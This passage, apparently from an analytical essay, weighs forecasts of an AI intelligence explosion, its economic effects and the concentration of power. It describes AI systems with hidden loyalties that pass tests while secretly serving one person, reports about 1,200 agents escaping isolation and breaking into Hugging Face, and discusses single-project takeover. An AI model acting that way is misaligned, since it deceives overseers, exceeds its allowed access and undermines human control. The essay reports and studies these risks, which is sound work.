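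Independent forecasters have no models to sell, but their forecasts aren't fully independent of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before she published it, and four days later their group published a forecast based mainly on the same report. When several of these forecasters agree on 2027, their agreement should count for much less than several separate pieces of evidence.

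It makes sense to trust insiders more about what current models can do, especially when an outside group has checked the figures. For claims about an intelligence explosion, their arguments matter more than where they work.

### The record of underestimates and the limits of scepticism

Outsiders with excellent forecasting records have made some of the worst mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (people chosen because their past predictions had been unusually accurate) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Williams contrasts this with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so inside access can't explain its success.

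Specialists have also been too cautious. At the beginning of 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written a month later, she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low. If the time horizon doubles every four months, 16 hours in March becomes about 76 hours in December.

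Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons could reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, managed about 2 hours and 17 minutes. He reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by half but expected a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than any model achieved.

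The underestimates are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI won't soon be able to do something. They don't justify moving every forecast date earlier by a fixed amount. Most of them concern what AI can do, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI will speed up its own progress.

Williams is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent. Like Thorstad, he holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks this scepticism has two limits. First, none of the arguments for it is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that they could be wrong, and societies should take that into account. Second, the best arguments show only that change will be slower, more uneven or smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

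His point about uncertainty is the stronger of the two. A government that sees a 5% chance of an intelligence explosion in 2027 still has good reason to prepare for one. Agreement about direction is less useful, because someone who expects automated AI research in 2028 can share it with someone who expects it in 2048, and it wouldn't tell Hanne whether she has two more years in her job or twenty.

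## Whether much better AI would quickly transform technology and the economy

An intelligence explosion would change AI itself, and would amount to a technological singularity only if it also changed the world. Williams separates three predictions that enthusiasts usually make together: that AI will soon speed up its own progress, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The third could be false even if the first two are true. Electricity took decades to change how people live, and a company with a superintelligent system would still need laboratories, factories, permits and customers.

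### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most detailed case for a fast transformation. They think that once AI can do almost all of the thinking in research, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Such a decade would come close to a technological singularity, because people would have so little time to influence how events unfolded.

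Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would allow the number of AI researchers of a given quality to grow 25-fold each year. If AI ever contributed as much to research as people do, total research effort would then grow many-fold each year instead of by a few percent.

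MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Jones model of innovation for this, applying it to technology as a whole instead of AI software. They set λ, the effect of adding researchers, at 0.75 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. These values make the returns to research effort only about 0.3, which is too low for better technology to keep progress accelerating by itself. Progress can still accelerate in their model because the extra research effort comes from improvements in AI.

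Research effort would have to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times as fast straight away. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find. After ten years, it would be roughly 600 times its original level.

Even their conservative case goes far beyond this. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Each year, efficiency still improves 2.5-fold, about the rate Tadepalli estimated from recent studies, and the compute for running models doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their table.) They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. Solving their equation exactly gives about 280, which doesn't change the conclusion.

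### Experiments that thinking can't replace

The calculation so far counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs would slow progress. In a footnote, they extend the model to include these other inputs, using figures that put labour at about 70% of the cost of research. They assume that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of the other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the borderline between substitutes and complements.

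The result depends heavily on this choice. Suppose that equipment and experiments stay fixed for the decade while AI research effort grows as in the conservative case:

| How thinking and physical research combine | Progress in ten years, at the past pace |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | about 280 years |
| Elasticity of 1 | about 170 years |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | at most 18 years |

In the last row, even unlimited thinking can raise total research effort only 3.3-fold. Progress starts out at most 2.5 times as fast as before, and it slows as ideas get harder to find. Nobody has measured this elasticity for research in general anywhere near these extremes, and when Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for AI research, they got two incompatible results.

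MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect that more thinking would greatly advance technology. An automated workforce could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching what it did in one year would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research using experimental methods.

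AlphaFold's predictions can save a lot of work, but a drug company that knows a protein's shape still has to find out whether a molecule that binds to it is safe, and a trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in another footnote that the case for a century of progress in a decade would no longer be clear if extra researchers eventually had almost nothing useful to do but wait for results.

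They also point out that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so there could be a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still. This is true of knowledge but less reassuring for the economy, because a hundred years' worth of new theorems wouldn't change most people's lives unless somebody could use them to make something.

### Machines that make machines

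A shortage of laboratories and factories would matter less if AI could also build them. In standard models of economic growth, workers set the limit. A firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone gets less and less from each new machine. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, output Y is proportional to the stock of machines K:

Y = A × K

Here A is a machine's yearly output as a share of its cost. If society reinvests a fraction s of its output, the stock of machines grows at a rate of s × A. If A is 25% and s is 20%, the stock grows by 5% a year, ignoring wear. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, but if automated research doubles A, the growth rate doubles too, and growth is faster than exponential for as long as A keeps rising.

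Cunningham and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived the conditions under which automation would cause accelerating or even explosive growth. Later models add more feedback loops. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a richer economy pays for more chips and data. These make AI more capable, which makes the economy richer still.

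MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to lead to an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories produce more robots and factories. They estimate that a $100,000 robot could replace a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because it could work about five times as many hours, it would earn its owner around $250,000 a year, less $25,000 in running costs, and pay for itself in under six months. These figures apply to the first robots on the market. As more arrived, the price of their work would fall, and so would the return. Today's robots can't do this work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their general dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person.

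Construction time is a firmer limit. New power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, even without permit delays, although Tesla's Shanghai factory took only ten months. If a set of automated factories can copy itself in two years, and three-quarters of them are always making more factories, industry would double about every two and a half years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but the growth would only be exponential, meaning that its percentage rate would stay constant rather than rise.

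At that rate, physical capacity would grow 16-fold in a decade. If laboratories and equipment grew as fast, the estimate in the table's pessimistic row would rise from 18 years of progress to about 42. This is well short of a century, but technology would still advance about four times as fast as it does now. This estimate also assumes that capable robots exist from the start.

Data centre construction gives some idea of how quickly investors can build when they expect large returns. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American projects will need about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the canal, railway or electrification booms took. But he also finds that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips do.

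MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the rewards would put governments under enormous pressure to remove such obstacles. They argue that if even one country waived its permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. This is a good answer to the objection about regulation, but it doesn't address the time it takes to build things like power stations.

### Adoption and the tasks that stay slow

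The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They compare it to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades. In their account, inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to use them are separate steps, and the pace of the later steps depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory around many small motors, which required new buildings, new habits and a generation of managers who understood the idea.

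Economists such as Charles Jones add that a process with many essential steps can go only as fast as its slowest steps. Dele, an imagined business owner, sells scheduling software to clinics. His AI agents might make the software perfect and almost free, but the clinics would still see no more patients than their nurses and rooms allowed. Spending would also shift towards whatever remained scarce. American agriculture became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1% of GDP, so another enormous improvement in farming would barely raise total output.

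Supporters of a fast transformation can answer that electricity is a poor comparison because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan the changes needed to use it, write the software and train the staff. A system that could do a person's whole job would also need less reorganisation around it than one that does a third of the job, and new companies could start with no old habits to change. This reply is strong for work done on computers, but weaker where the delay comes from a safety trial, a court or a customer who wants to deal with a person.

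One reply to Jones is that, as in AI research, slow tasks hold back the rest only until machines can do them. If AI took over the last few per cent of tasks within a year or two, growth could go from modest to explosive with little warning. If that took thirty years, growth would stay ordinary in the meantime, even with AI that surpassed human mathematicians. The two sides mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about how long it will take AI to become able to do the remaining tasks.

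### What sped up in 2026

Mathematics has changed fastest. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them.

OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of these results were complete solutions and another 27% settled special cases. By their count, the results cover 90 of the problems that AI models rank as the top 500 open problems in mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result cost only $100 to $1,000 in compute.

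Mathematics is the most favourable case possible, because it needs no laboratory, software can check a proof, and proving a theorem doesn't require businesses to reorganise. Even so, it is a serious problem for the view that change always comes gradually. As recently as April 2025, Patel said he knew of no discovery that a language model had made.

Other fields have moved much less. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries up to early August, before the largest mathematical results:

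| Measure | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in the web browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | about 50 rating points a year | no sign of acceleration |

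METR found that, overall, the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematics somewhat, while the improvement of algorithms had not clearly accelerated. The last result is the most surprising, because Patel and others expect AI to advance fastest where a program can check the answer, and a program can easily check whether a chess engine wins more games or a small language model trains faster. Easy checking is evidently not enough to guarantee a clear acceleration.

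METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more looking for security flaws. Some problems may suit language models better than others. Or companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, which seems plausible for AI research, where the discoveries are worth the most. If secrecy is the main reason, outsiders can learn little from the public record about progress inside frontier companies. If the problems themselves are harder for AI, the record is a reason not to predict AI's progress in the rest of science from its progress in mathematics.

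In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found even less change in a large collection of papers up to June. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where many were about language models. Individual papers did not seem to contain more results, judging by their number of figures, tables and theorems. But counting theorems doesn't distinguish important ones from trivial ones, and the data don't cover the summer.

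### From discoveries to output

A discovery also has to be useful to someone. When Aaronson (2026) wrote *The Mathocalypse* in October, he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results. He had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, unless people also left AI to understand and apply them. Those two routes could take very different amounts of time. If people have to absorb the ideas first, hundreds of new papers will wait for the few specialists who can read them.

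Computer security shows a similar gap. According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, quoted by METR, the number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were found to be exploiting rose by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw is reported, so the number exploited may still catch up.

So far, AI has affected the economy as a whole more through spending on it than through its use. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare actual GDP with what it would have been without the boom in data centres. Furman estimates that the construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These estimates leave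 out any gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear, though the signs are "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent improvement in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, whereas in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a century of progress in a decade means that technology alone raises productivity by about 12% a year.

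These figures are evidence against expecting the economy to respond as soon as AI excels at something. In 2026, AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, yet economists could barely detect its effect in the productivity statistics. The figures don't refute the forecast, though, because it starts from the point at which AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, and nobody claims that AI has reached that point.

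A better test will come from fields between mathematics and the wider economy, such as materials science and drug discovery, where AI can do much of the thinking but somebody has to run the experiments. If laboratories stayed about the same size but produced useful new materials several times faster, thinking would be replacing experiments, as the upper rows of the table assume. If researchers had ten times as many promising candidates but tested no more of them than before, the bottom row would be closer to the truth.

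### Whether steady progress would be enough

In November, the economics writer Noah Smith suggested in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that discussions of AI safety may be framed the wrong way. Almost every one he comes across is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. If steady progress is already enough to transform the world, people will have to deal with very powerful AI whether or not its development accelerates.

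There are good reasons to think that much better AI would quickly transform technology and the economy. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows by the same factor every year, so there is no intelligence explosion, but there are still centuries of progress in a decade if thinking can largely replace experiments. The events of 2026 also support the claim. By September, AI had already changed the work of mathematicians and of the people who maintain OpenSSL, even though Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was still too weak to sustain itself.

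Conversely, an intelligence explosion could produce superintelligence in a year but change daily life no faster than steady progress would have, because clinical trials and building power stations would still take time. An intelligence explosion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid economic transformation.

But speed still matters for anything that has to keep pace with AI itself, so Smith's question has a different answer for a regulator than for someone forecasting GDP. Suppose a government needs three years to write and pass a law on dangerous uses of AI. At today's pace of research, the law would arrive three years out of date. If AI research went ten times as fast, the law would be behind by what is now thirty years of progress. Many of the most worrying uses, such as breaking into computer systems, need no factories or trials, so slow construction would not protect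 against them.

Steady progress also isn't guaranteed, because it has relied on companies buying more chips every year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to invest more than $800 billion combined in 2026, which would be the first time their investment exceeded what their operations bring in. If investors lost patience, steady progress would slow, but a software intelligence explosion could still happen on the chips companies had already bought.

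## Whether a small group could drive an intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion would run on chips that companies already own, and very few companies own enough of them. This raises the question of whether a small group could drive the whole process. That could mean that the research would need few people, that few people would have access to the systems doing it, or that those people would gain lasting power. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might need hardly any researchers but sell its best model to everyone, or it might keep the model to itself for a year and then lose its lead.

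### How many people the research would need

Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million automated researchers adapts a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It judged from OpenAI's hardware and ChatGPT's usage that the company could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how one measures a person's working day:

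| Measure of a day's human work | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Eight hours of thinking at 380 words a minute (240,000 tokens) | 80 million |
| Tokens that GPT-5 needs for tasks that take people a known time (800,000 to 8 million) | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| The computing power of a human brain | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the estimates from thinking speed and timed tasks. The comparison with the brain is an older approach. Even 100,000 is ten times the number of people who work at all the frontier companies, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000. Many of those people aren't researchers. One company's AIs could therefore outnumber the people in the field even if the calculation is badly wrong, provided AI can do the job at all.

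That condition matters more than the exact number. The calculation covers tasks that models can already do, and Epoch AI warns that 7 million digital workers could not take over 7 million jobs. If expert-level AI needed 100 times as much compute for a day's work as today's models, Chan and colleagues' 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which is still a very large research staff. If it needed 10,000 times as much, the number would fall to 2,000, fewer than the companies employ now.

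The company would also have to stop serving customers, because the estimates assume it would use all the compute that runs its models for research. If it used a tenth of that compute for research, it would have 700,000 automated researchers by Epoch AI's estimate, or 2 million by Chan and colleagues' estimate.

People still have to step in on many of the longer tasks. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people by any means. Companies might then need only a few people to set goals and others to keep the data centres running. If they already had enough chips, they would not need the many thousands of people who make them.

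### Who can use the best models

About one person in 800,000 works at a frontier AI company. Compute is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so a newcomer would need extraordinary amounts of money to compete.

Companies also use their models before anyone else can. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, because current reporting rules either don't properly cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

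Seventeen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like company culture and government action.

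The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company wouldn't want to speed up its competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited compute. A chip that serves customers can't do research at the same time, and one former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. However, ten interviewees thought companies would have to release their models to earn money and satisfy investors. Seven expected governments to intervene, and one of them thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself.

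One PhD student expected companies to do both, keeping their largest models for themselves and selling cheaper ones trained to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Customers would then have useful AI but no access to the models that were building the next generation.

Safety measures can also widen this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause may well prevent harm, but it also extends the period when only insiders can use the newest models.

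There is therefore good evidence that a few thousand people get the best models first, often months before anyone else. There is much weaker evidence that they could keep such models to themselves for years, because the companies need revenue and thousands of employees could leak what they know.

### Whether one project could outrun the world

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could overtake everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it goes from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful.

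Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, meaning a small number of deep insights into how a mind should work. A small team that had those insights could build an AI able to improve its own design. The improvements would stay with that AI, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned or use each other's code. The gains would therefore compound inside one system while the rest of the world barely advanced.

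Hanson also expected growth to become very fast, and guessed that the economy might double every week to every month. But he thought the whole economy would speed up together. In his account, dozens of factors improve together, and growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Industry took off when networks of specialists formed, which no single inventor could have arranged. He also thought that a mind needs a lot of accumulated knowledge, and that AIs could buy and sell parts of minds like any other product.

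Hanson estimated how much a lone project's system would have to grow to take over the world. Because there are roughly 10 billion people, it would have to become about 10 billion times as capable as one person, and it would start out far less capable than one person. He concluded that it would have to grow by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>, or over sixty doublings, without the rest of the world catching up. Yudkowsky replied that growth of a hundredfold to a millionfold beyond the critical point would be enough to develop nanotechnology, which would provide the remaining capability.

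Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted theories already tested on familiar cases, such as economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that those cases all involved human brains of a fixed design, so they were weak evidence about a mind that could redesign itself.

Yudkowsky thought his argument would hold even if foom took two years rather than happening overnight. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

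Modern AI has come closer to Hanson's picture in several ways. Frontier models need vast amounts of data and compute, and thousands of people work on them. No lone team has pulled ahead with a secret theory of intelligence. Almost all the leading models are transformers, so a method that works at one company often works at another, and incompatible designs have largely stopped being a barrier to sharing. Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his view in the debate had suggested.

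But Yudkowsky was right that an AI able to do one difficult human job could learn many others. The leading models are general systems, and there is no thriving market in which AIs buy specialised parts of minds from one another. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so improvements could stay within one company even where they would be easy to share.

Neither position has been properly tested, because AI has not yet done most of the research on its own successors. Language models may also not be the last step. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future approach to AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which would revive Yudkowsky's small-team scenario. The author admits that this belief is unusual and very different from what happened with language models. In *AI 2027*, the same gap takes millions of person-years. The low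 figure is a guess about a technology nobody has built, but if it were right, the size of today's companies would offer little protection.

### Intelligence as a society

A more radical objection to the lone project is that intelligence never belonged to individuals. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the idea of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people build on what others knew without having to rediscover it. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the system of accounts was in a sense more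 intelligent than he was.

They expect the next explosion to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and to grow like a city. They also cite experiments on reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. These models produce something like an internal debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. When researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems.

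This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would be one huge mind, but it doesn't follow that many people would control it. If debate among many perspectives makes AI more intelligent, a company with millions of agents can run that debate in its own data centre. The DeepSeek experiments even suggest that one model can supply all the perspectives.

The argument is stronger if the missing perspectives can come only from outside, for example from doctors who know why a treatment fails in practice. A company that cut itself off from its customers would lose this knowledge. The loss might not matter much for AI research, where software can check many of the results.

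### What a three-month lead would mean

Suppose automation makes a company's research ten times as fast when the company is three months ahead of its closest rival. In the three months the rival takes to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up tenfold too, it is still three months behind by the calendar, but the gap between the two companies' systems is ten times what it was.

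For comparison, Claude's time horizon grew from four minutes to 12 hours in about two years. Ord warns that self-improvement could similarly widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

The rival would have to copy each advance within about nine days to keep the gap down to three months of progress at the old pace. Current leads are much longer. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

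The best evidence on imitation comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were four months behind the best closed models, a figure Chan and colleagues cite. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months.

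These lags are short enough to make a lasting monopoly look unlikely at today's pace. But they are lags between open models and closed models that the public can use. If a company uses a new model internally for two months before release, a three-month lag becomes five months. Imitators can also train their own systems on the answers of released models. If companies stopped releasing their best models, the lag could grow at the time it mattered most.

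People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. If Hanne, the engineer at a frontier company, moves to a competitor, she brings a sense of which experiments worked and which were a waste of time. That can save her new employer months. But if agents did the research, she may know only what was in their reports, and they may work so fast that this is out of date by the time she starts her new job.

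Theft could be much faster, since a stolen copy of a model's weights works as soon as the thief has the chips to run it. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, and would need to steal again each time the leader built a better model.

The lead would also matter less if progress soon reached a ceiling, because a rival three months behind would reach the same ceiling about three months later. Whether those three months had any lasting effect would depend on what the leader could do in that time.

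### From a lead to lasting power

A company with far better AI than anyone else would still face governments, courts, armies and competitors. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might turn a modest lead in cyberwarfare into a decisive one. People with secret access to a frontier system could use it to persuade important decision-makers. Even before anyone has a decisive lead, rivals who fear one might threaten to attack first.

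Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most direct argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials, and any of them could refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need to win them over. The researchers describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
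- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems that pass every test but secretly serve that person, and an army or a government then puts them to use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

The argument requires only AI good enough to replace the people who might refuse, not an intelligence explosion. An explosion would make the danger worse by giving institutions less time to respond and increasing the advantage of whoever had access first.

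Open loyalty is the easiest of these to prevent, because replacing an army takes years and involves visible decisions about budgets and equipment. Today's robots also couldn't replace most soldiers. Exclusive access is a more immediate danger, since hacking and persuasion need no robots and companies already use models that outsiders can't use. Hidden loyalty is hard to assess, because a successful case would look like an ordinary, well-behaved system.

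Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several groups access to the most capable ones, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and giving civil society timely access to AI that can detect abuses. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems in different branches of government check one another. For example, a court's AI might examine whether a ministry's risk assessments were constitutional.

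All these checks depend on people setting them up early, because legal safeguards can take years to establish and a leader who already controls the systems has little reason to accept them. Some simpler checks would exist anyway. Data centres need electricity and stand on some government's territory, so a state could shut down a company that tried to seize power, although this offers no protection if the people seizing power run the state.

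The small group would also have to control its own AI, which may be the hardest part. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company's leaders can't count on millions of agents to obey them if the company can't reliably control 1,200 in a test.

Many AI researchers take the concentration of power seriously, and it was one of the concerns Field and colleagues' interviewees raised most often. There is less evidence for lasting power than for limited access, however. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody has data on how often it would succeed.

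### Decisions that a few people already make

The leaders of frontier companies can make decisions that affect everyone without staging a coup. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

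In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length.

Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors haven't stopped. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction, such as the United States. By that definition, a company that waits alone does little to pace AI if another company reaches the same level soon afterwards. No company can prevent an intelligence explosion just by holding back, even if one company might be able to start one.

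Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions, and wants laws that apply to every company. The essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of self-improvement. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

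These waits would lengthen the generation time. Suppose that each loop doubles ability, that a training run takes 91 days, and that the company makes no progress while it waits:

| Wait after each training run | Loops per year | Gain in ability per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 16 times |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 5 times |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 4 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep using its previous model during the wait and save the resulting ideas for the next training run. It might also avoid the rule for much stronger models by releasing many slightly stronger ones. Even so, a wait required of everyone could slow the loop far more than a single delay at one company.

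In the essay, Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the company's June call for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI was genuine. The November delay is some evidence against this view, since Anthropic lost time in a close race, but six weeks is a small loss for a company that may be ahead.

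Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. A law could require both, but it would also give a government the power to decide which companies may proceed. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except the one it favoured.

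## What it would mean for the people most exposed to AI

AI has so far changed the work of the people who build it much more than it has changed employment figures. Most evidence about these builders comes from their employers, and most evidence about heavy users comes from the users' own estimates. Economists have better records for workers in exposed jobs, but those records mainly cover years when AI was much weaker. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so claims about how one would affect any of these people are inferences.

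### Builders who now check the work of agents

In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews and analysed 200,000 records of coding sessions. According to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, staff used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. Of the work they did with Claude, 27% would not have been done without it.

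These figures are already out of date. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, summarised by Gaugr, the median estimate was that staff produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Over the previous year, staff had needed to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often.

Much of the job is now checking AI's work. Clark describes a "verification layer" of people at Anthropic who check what a much larger number of agents produce. Claude also writes many of the documents staff use to discuss strategy, so they are working out how to show which parts Claude wrote and which parts they endorse.

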